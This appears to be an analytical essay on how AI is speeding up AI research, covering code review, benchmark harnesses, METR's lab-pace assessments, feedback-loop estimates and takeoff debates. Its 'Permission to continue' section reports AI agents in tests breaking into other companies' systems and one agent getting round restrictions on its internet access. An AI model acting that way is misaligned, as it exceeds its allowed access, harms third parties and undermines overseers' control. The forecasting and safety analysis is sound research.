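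It is harder to say whether AI review was a good replacement for human review. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and they didn't open unusually many bug fixes in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Perhaps many of the old human reviews were unnecessary, or perhaps the new arrangement lets through faults that take months to appear, in which case the company will have to spend time fixing them later.

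Something similar may be happening in AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no trace of AI. For those with traces, the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared after reweighting by contributor, so it may be due more to who uses AI than to AI itself. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30 per cent. But their rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written code, so AI can't explain all of the difference.

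The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. Anthropic describes this as a case of Amdahl's law. A laboratory under pressure can remove this bottleneck by checking less, so review limits the speed of research only while the laboratory insists on careful checking.

### From code to finished software

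Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed AI's effect through more of the production process. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting each of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

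| Output | With AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every stage. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work that remains, and estimate a very low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. At that elasticity, in the simple formula with two equally weighted components, unlimited improvement in one would raise output by only 26 per cent. Their model has several stages, and AI helps at more than one, so its bound may be different.

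They also found that new apps became more common overall across four large app marketplaces from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't increase in any of the four. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet.

Part of the shrinkage probably comes from what the researchers counted. An AI tool can write 17 times as many lines without doing 17 times as much work, and a release that contains twice as many improvements still counts as one release. The true gain could therefore be smaller than the figure at the top of the table and larger than the one at the bottom. Still, counting problems seem unlikely to explain a fall from 2.8 to 1.3.

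An AI laboratory might lose less of the gain than these developers did. Its researchers can use a better training program the same day, without packaging it for the public or waiting for customers to discover it. Its code also tends to be fairly new, and He and colleagues found that AI raised the number of pull requests by 44 per cent in newer projects but by only a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones. But unlike most app developers, a laboratory has to test its ideas in expensive experiments.

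### Research judgement

Code is only part of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the rest. They gave an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days to answer each question and write its own paper. It had $3,000 to spend on running the model, plus an allowance for experiments. The original researchers then graded the results as if reviewing for the conference.

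The agent did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. It proposed directions similar to those of the human researchers, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial data. It gave up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed its approach after that. Repeating one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar results.

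The agent lacked the judgement to see that an approach had failed and to think of a better one. It had enough money, since it left more than half of its model budget unspent each time. AI reviewers also pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, but the agent responded by adding caveats.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But Kirgis and colleagues describe the papers as unambiguously poor, and both reviewers were confident of their scores. This is good evidence that, in mid-2026, AI agents still needed people for this part of research.

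It's weaker evidence that they will keep needing them, because the models' judgement may improve. Cunningham and colleagues summarise a comparison from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in which Claude models from 2025 made better research decisions than human researchers 50 per cent of the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. Choosing well at one point in a project is easier than running the whole project, and Anthropic was testing its own models. But the trend suggests that research judgement may not meet the second condition for long.

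*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways that AI progress can speed up research. More efficient AI does more research on the same chips, while more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Under Amdahl's law, cutting people's share of the working time from 20 to 5 per cent would raise the maximum speedup from 5 times to 20 times. Ten thousand more efficient copies of today's agents might therefore achieve less than one new model with better judgement. Neither this calculation nor the paper's model includes shortages of computing power for experiments.

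### What the laboratories report about themselves

AI companies have better data on this than anyone else, but outsiders can't check most of what they publish. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research, up from under 1 per cent in February, based on ratings made by Anthropic's own models. In the same month, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI.

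The two statements are compatible. If 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The comparison is rough, because a share of projects isn't a share of time, but it shows how AI could lead a quarter of the work without doubling the pace.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how AI is speeding up research inside OpenAI. By mid-August, according to the company's account as quoted in Fortune (2026), its research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. This figure measures how much the agents work, not how much they achieve. If an agent's day were worth a researcher's day, the agents and researchers together would do about four times as much as the researchers alone. If it were worth a tenth as much, they would do about 1.3 times as much.

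OpenAI also says it has met its goal of building an "automated research intern". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the intern is a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's definition of the intern is compatible with what Kirgis and colleagues found, because people still choose the problem and define it well.

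Companies often rely on staff surveys to judge how much AI helps their employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review of Anthropic's claims about its models up to Claude Opus 4.6, cites research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also criticises Anthropic's argument for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it.

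### Whether the loop is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether better AI already speeds up research enough for progress to accelerate without additional people or chips. In their model, this happens if

return to research × response of research to better AI × response of AI to better algorithms > 1

They measure AI's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Making algorithms three times as efficient adds about seven points to a model's score. It also uses up easy discoveries, so they estimate that a laboratory then needs about three times the research effort to maintain the same growth rate. Progress therefore accelerates by itself only if those seven points more than triple the research effort, a gain of about 15 per cent per point.

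They estimate the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was uncertain and possibly zero. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, so seven points would raise research effort only about 1.9 times, and progress wouldn't accelerate by itself.

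This calculation is rough, because the engineers were describing Mythos Preview, while the 16 points measure the gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported a gain of between 1.4 and 2 times, and even 2 times would be only about 4 per cent per point.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. Suppose productivity rose from 1 to 1.5 over the first ten points and from 1.5 to 4 over the last six. The average would still be 9 per cent, but each of the last six points would have added about 18 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the true gain per point has been rising.

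The threshold is uncertain too. They set the return to research at 1, whereas *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If those estimates measure the same thing, the threshold could be as low as 8 per cent, and a gain of 9 per cent would be just enough. I. J. Good's feedback loop was probably not self-sustaining in mid-2026, but the estimates don't rule it out, and a modest improvement in AI's usefulness to researchers could make it self-sustaining.

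### Permission to continue

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after its own models broke into other organisations during tests. In September another OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards.

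These delays happened because the companies judged that it wasn't safe to continue training, even though they had the ideas, code and chips they needed. A more capable model doesn't automatically remove this bottleneck and may make it worse, because its failures can do more damage and give people more reason to stop. But better AI could also help build the safeguards that let training restart.

If a new generation of models takes a year to develop, a two-week pause takes up about 4 per cent of that time. If AI reduced the other 50 weeks of work to four, the same pause would take up a third of the cycle. Safety tests, audits and approvals that hardly slow research today could therefore become its main constraint if companies and governments keep them as they are.

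People outside the laboratory can withhold permission too. Even a laboratory that had automated all of its research would need data centres for its chips, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

How long permission remains a bottleneck depends on who has to give it. OpenAI could end its own pauses whenever it chose, and its rivals could keep training while they lasted. Such pauses slow the whole field only if the leading companies stop together or governments require them to.

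## Which unit a takeoff model should track

Takeoff forecasters have to choose what to plot against time. If abilities belong to whole systems, they have reason to plot something larger than the model, but they still have to choose among several systems. In this table, each unit is part of the one below it.

| Unit | What people measure | Who measures it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One score from many benchmarks | Epoch AI | Speed, price and number of copies |
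| Model with its harness | Tasks or games completed | METR and other testing organisations | Gains from dividing work among agents |
| Population of agents | Results of agent teams, or total working time of all copies | Academic researchers, OpenAI | How much the extra work is worth |
| Laboratory | Pace at which its models improve | Anthropic, METR | What rivals are doing |
| Economy or civilisation | Output, revenue, share of work automated | Economists, statistical offices | A small part that improves quickly |

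### Two ways to raise a score

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. The benchmark belongs to a series that François Chollet began in 2019. When the organisation ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 per cent.

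According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September on the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. On the same day it scored 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter, a harness that preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and uses "compaction", which replaces a long history with a summary. The new model added about 62 points in the old harness, and changing the harness added another 37.

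OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained in July why these settings matter. In the official harness, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each time. It also lost its oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut its output to about a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in this result because it sells access to the settings, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also suggest that the settings matter.

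ARC Prize's scores for different amounts of reasoning suggest that there is no single answer to how much of the 99.9 per cent is due to the model and how much to the harness.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

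Going from low to maximum effort more than triples the score on the Standard harness but makes almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. The value of extra reasoning depends on whether the harness keeps it, much as the value of a better pelorus operator depended on whether the compass worked. The low score for low effort is odd. One guess is that a model that can't reason privately may write more of its thinking into its notes, which the Standard harness does keep.

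Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this comparison, which The Next Web had also published. On the Standard harness, the rise was from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. A forecaster who extrapolates from the rise from 7.8 to 99.9 includes a one-time gain from restoring the model's memory.

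The higher score is still more relevant to takeoff, because a laboratory that uses AI for research will give it the best harness available. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

A larger unit would also change the comparison with people. In another harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could run its own programs. It wrote a navigation program for one maze game, then added others for combat and for predicting patrol movements. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no scratch pad. People with pencils and computers might well have needed fewer moves too.

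### Time horizons and the capabilities index

AI forecasters probably use METR's time horizons more than any other measure. METR tests each model on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's length by how long it takes skilled people (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). It then fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. For GPT-5 it was about two hours and 17 minutes.

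METR chooses a harness for each model by first trying the model on a small set of practice tasks, so the time horizon measures the model and harness together. To check how much this choice matters, METR (2026) compared its own simple harnesses with two commercial ones, testing Claude Opus 4.5 with Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 with OpenAI's Codex. It resampled its results many times to allow for chance. Claude Code beat METR's harness in 50.7 per cent of the resamples, and Codex did so in 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

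The harness mattered much more on ARC-AGI-3 than in METR's tests, probably because METR's simple harnesses gave the models what they needed for the tasks, whereas ARC Prize's Standard harness left out something essential. If so, fixing a bad harness can greatly increase capability, but elaborating a good one may add very little. However, METR tested only two models, both now old, and its tests don't allow anyone to check the work, although most people use Claude Code and Codex with somebody checking it.

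Harnesses with similar success rates can also use very different numbers of tokens, which someone tracking only success rates would miss. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that changing the harness shifted a model's success rate by at most eight percentage points but changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40. If a laboratory's supply of chips is fixed, a harness that needs 40 times as many tokens per solved task solves about a fortieth as many tasks.

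METR also deliberately leaves out gains from parallel work, counting a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. That makes sense for measuring difficulty, but a laboratory with a thousand agents may care a lot about how quickly its agents can finish those problems. METR has also reached the limit of what it can measure. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and by September it had added no newer model.

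The Epoch Capabilities Index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with six a year for models without reasoning. Globaia, a website that charts the index, lists a latest best score of 174. It also gives GPT-4 122, whereas Epoch AI's table, which ends before Astra, gave it 126. The scale has probably shifted, so it isn't safe to join the two series.

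The index, unlike METR's tasks, has room above its current top score, but it ignores speed and price. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both models have a fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly at twice the price. Using this mode shouldn't change a model's score on the index, but it could save a research team a lot of waiting.

Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale. When Epoch AI tests for acceleration, it takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. The same data plotted in hours would curve sharply upwards.

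### Agents tested alone

All of these measures test what one agent can do alone. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, criticise this habit and distinguish two forms of individualism behind it. *Ontological* individualism treats intelligence as a property of a single person or system. *Methodological* individualism measures it in settings where an agent acts alone. They observe that most AI benchmarks take the methodological approach, and that people who define artificial general intelligence often propose tests of individual agents. One of their examples is Chollet, whose 2017 essay had argued that intelligence depends on a whole civilisation.

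Their main concern is political. They argue that the choice of what to measure influences which systems companies build and whom those systems serve. But the distinction is also useful for forecasting, because either form can occur without the other. For example, a test can isolate a whole team of agents on a sealed computer, or it can require a single model to negotiate with colleagues.

Researchers have begun to address the first form by testing teams of agents, as Kim and colleagues did with their 260 combinations. The second is harder to fix. METR says that most jobs involve interacting with other people and that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work. We can't tell in general which way this biases the results. An agent may do worse in an organisation that never gives it clear instructions, or better with a colleague who tells it that its approach has failed.

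### What takeoff models already track

The best-known recent takeoff models don't assume that one mind improves itself in isolation. The distributed-cognition critique would seriously undermine them if they did. Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model, for example, covers the whole economy. Takeoff begins when AI could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive work, weighted by its economic value, and ends when it could do all of it. Investors pay for chips and research, which produce AI that can take over more tasks, including research on chips and software. The tasks are complements, so the ones that people still do limit the gains from automating the rest. Davidson thought it about as likely as not that takeoff would last less than three years.

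The critique does affect Davidson's assumption that the share of tasks AI can do depends on how much computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, went into training it. This assumption ties a measure of the economy to how a model was trained. If many tasks also require trust, access or good colleagues, a model could be capable enough years before anyone can hand those tasks over. Davidson partly avoids the problem by counting what AI "could readily" automate, but this is much harder to observe than what it does automate.

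Forethought's software feedback loop concerns a smaller system. It assumes that the supply of chips is fixed and that AI does all the research on better software, so it tracks the combined effort of a population of AI researchers. In 2025 Forethought estimated a probability of about 60 per cent that the loop would fit more than three years of progress into one, but only about 20 per cent that it would fit in more than ten. The critique affects the loop's starting point, since AI has to do all the research, including the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found lacking. It also gives a reason to check whether the fixed supply of chips becomes a bottleneck.

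The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, tracks how much AI speeds up research. If a company achieves in one week what would have taken it a week and a half without AI, the speed-up is 1.5. One of the project's milestones, the "superhuman coder", is defined by what a population of agents can do. To reach it, a company must be able to use 5 per cent of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

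However, the project estimates when this will happen by extrapolating METR's time horizons, so its dates are based on agents working alone on tidy tasks, even though its speed estimates describe a laboratory. The forecasters add time to account for the difference between benchmarks and real work. Based on the critique, this allowance seems to deserve more scrutiny than the trend line.

Some developers' safety thresholds are based on how fast a laboratory makes progress. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for fitting two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one year. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of the same year defined its highest level of self-improvement as either an agent that surpasses human research scientists or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A laboratory could meet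 the second definition with thousands of mediocre but well-organised agents.

None of these models or thresholds requires a single mind working alone. The critique weakens them much less than it weakens the older picture of a single program that rewrites its own code until nobody can stop it.

### Testing a laboratory's pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November 2026, gives an estimate of this kind for a whole laboratory. A small team examined internal data and interviewed staff over 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

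METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, although Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this number very uncertain. METR also found no sign of an important bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study.

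The figure of 1.9 depends on many choices. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The tests also favour work with clear answers. Still, this is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up a whole laboratory's research, and it makes a large bottleneck soon less likely.

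In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure, saying the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR regards these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a gain for one person isn't a gain for the company. The two figures also have different baselines, since the lower one compares the laboratory with its own earlier pace, when it was already using some AI. If the baselines were the same and both figures were right, Amdahl's law would imply that about 48 per cent of the original research time had not sped up at all.

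The choice of unit also affects whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. In November, Anthropic decided that its new Mythos 5.2 did not trigger its threshold for accelerating research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that Anthropic could not have been confident of this after METR's report, but he notes that METR's estimate included a later internal model. Assessing the whole laboratory would be simpler than assessing one model at a time against a threshold for the company's overall pace, because the company would not have to decide how much of that pace each model caused.

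### Dates and speeds

Counting internal models can also change when an acceleration seems to begin. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could see one jump at Mythos and no lasting change in the rate. Including unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend. He also judges that the result puts progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*. A forecaster who followed only public releases would have dated the speed-up later or missed it.

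Measured speed also changes when the unit grows from one company to the whole industry. Epoch AI's table of public models allows a rough comparison over two periods, the first from February 2024 to September or October 2025 and the second from then to June 2026.

| Gain in index points a year | First period | Second period | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's best public model | 12.9 | 22.4 | 1.7 |
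| Best public model from any company | 14.8 | 18.2 | 1.2 |

Anthropic's rate of progress nearly doubled, while the rate at the industry's leading edge rose by about a fifth, so the size of the speedup depends on whose progress we count. The gap is partly due to Anthropic catching up, as its best model was more than three points behind the leader in the autumn of 2025 and held the lead by June. A company can catch up by learning from its rivals as well as by using its own AI. These figures use only the first and last model in each period, so other dates would give different ratios.

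### Whether one laboratory can pull ahead

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to improve its own design could go from modest ability to overwhelming power before anyone else caught up. Most of its gains would come from changes to its own code, which rivals with different designs couldn't easily buy or copy. Hanson thought that growth comes mainly from many small innovations spread across an economy. Firms trade, imitate one another and hire one another's staff, so a single firm rarely outgrows all the others combined.

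Hanson estimated that the human economy had doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years in the industrial era. Another speed-up in the same proportions would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. He expected the whole economy to share in this growth. A takeoff can therefore be extremely fast without giving one actor control. Distributed cognition doesn't settle which of the two views is right, because it explains how a laboratory's parts produce a discovery together but not how long the laboratory can keep the discovery to itself.

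The public record so far favours Hanson. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023 and that no model since has led for as long. Globaia counts 12 occasions when the lead passed from one company to another. But these figures cover only released models, and a laboratory with a large internal lead might prefer not to release its best model.

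METR's report contains some evidence for both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Anthropic redacted most of the information that METR had found most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish says that revealing what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster. If he is right, the discoveries would work elsewhere, as Hanson would expect. But Anthropic can keep them secret, at least for a while, as Yudkowsky's scenario requires.

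The same delay gives the leader a larger advantage when capability grows faster. Suppose a rival is always six months behind the leader. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, even though the rival copies just as quickly. Hanson would have to answer that copying speeds up too, perhaps because AI helps rivals work out what the leader did. Evidence on how quickly discoveries spread would therefore be more useful than another measurement of the leading model's capability.

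### The price of a large unit

The best unit for a takeoff model is the smallest system that contains the feedback loop the model describes. If better software leads to better software on the same chips, that system is the laboratory. If the loop also runs through AI-designed chips, the system includes the chip industry, and if AI pays for its own expansion through higher output, it includes much of the economy too. A unit that is too small leaves out possible bottlenecks, but a larger unit also has drawbacks.

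The most obvious drawback of tracking a larger unit is that it is harder to measure. Anyone with access to a model can test it on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, whereas METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to estimate the company's pace and couldn't publish most of its best evidence. Nick Bostrom uses a still larger unit when he compares superintelligence with the combined intellectual ability of all humanity, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think may be impossible to measure.

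Tracking a large unit can also hide rapid improvement in one part of it. If AI made up 1 per cent of an economy and doubled in a year, it would add only one percentage point to that year's growth. Laboratories could have built several more generations of models by the time the effect was obvious in national statistics.

AI companies' combined revenue can grow faster even if no single company's growth speeds up, because the faster-growing companies become a larger share of the total. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing by three to four times a year and Anthropic by about ten, so Anthropic's share of the total was rising.

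Take two imaginary companies that start with revenues of 20 and 1. The larger grows 3.5-fold every year and the smaller tenfold.

| Year | Larger company | Smaller company | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1 | |
| 1 | 70 | 10 | 3.8-fold |
| 2 | 245 | 100 | 4.3-fold |
| 3 | 858 | 1,000 | 5.4-fold |
| 4 | 3,001 | 10,000 | 7.0-fold |

The total's growth rate rises every year, although neither company's does, because the faster-growing company makes up more and more of the industry. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude instead that AI revenue had begun to drive its own growth. They might also overlook the faster-growing company in the first year, when it barely affects the total. Publishing each company's figures alongside the total would prevent both mistakes.
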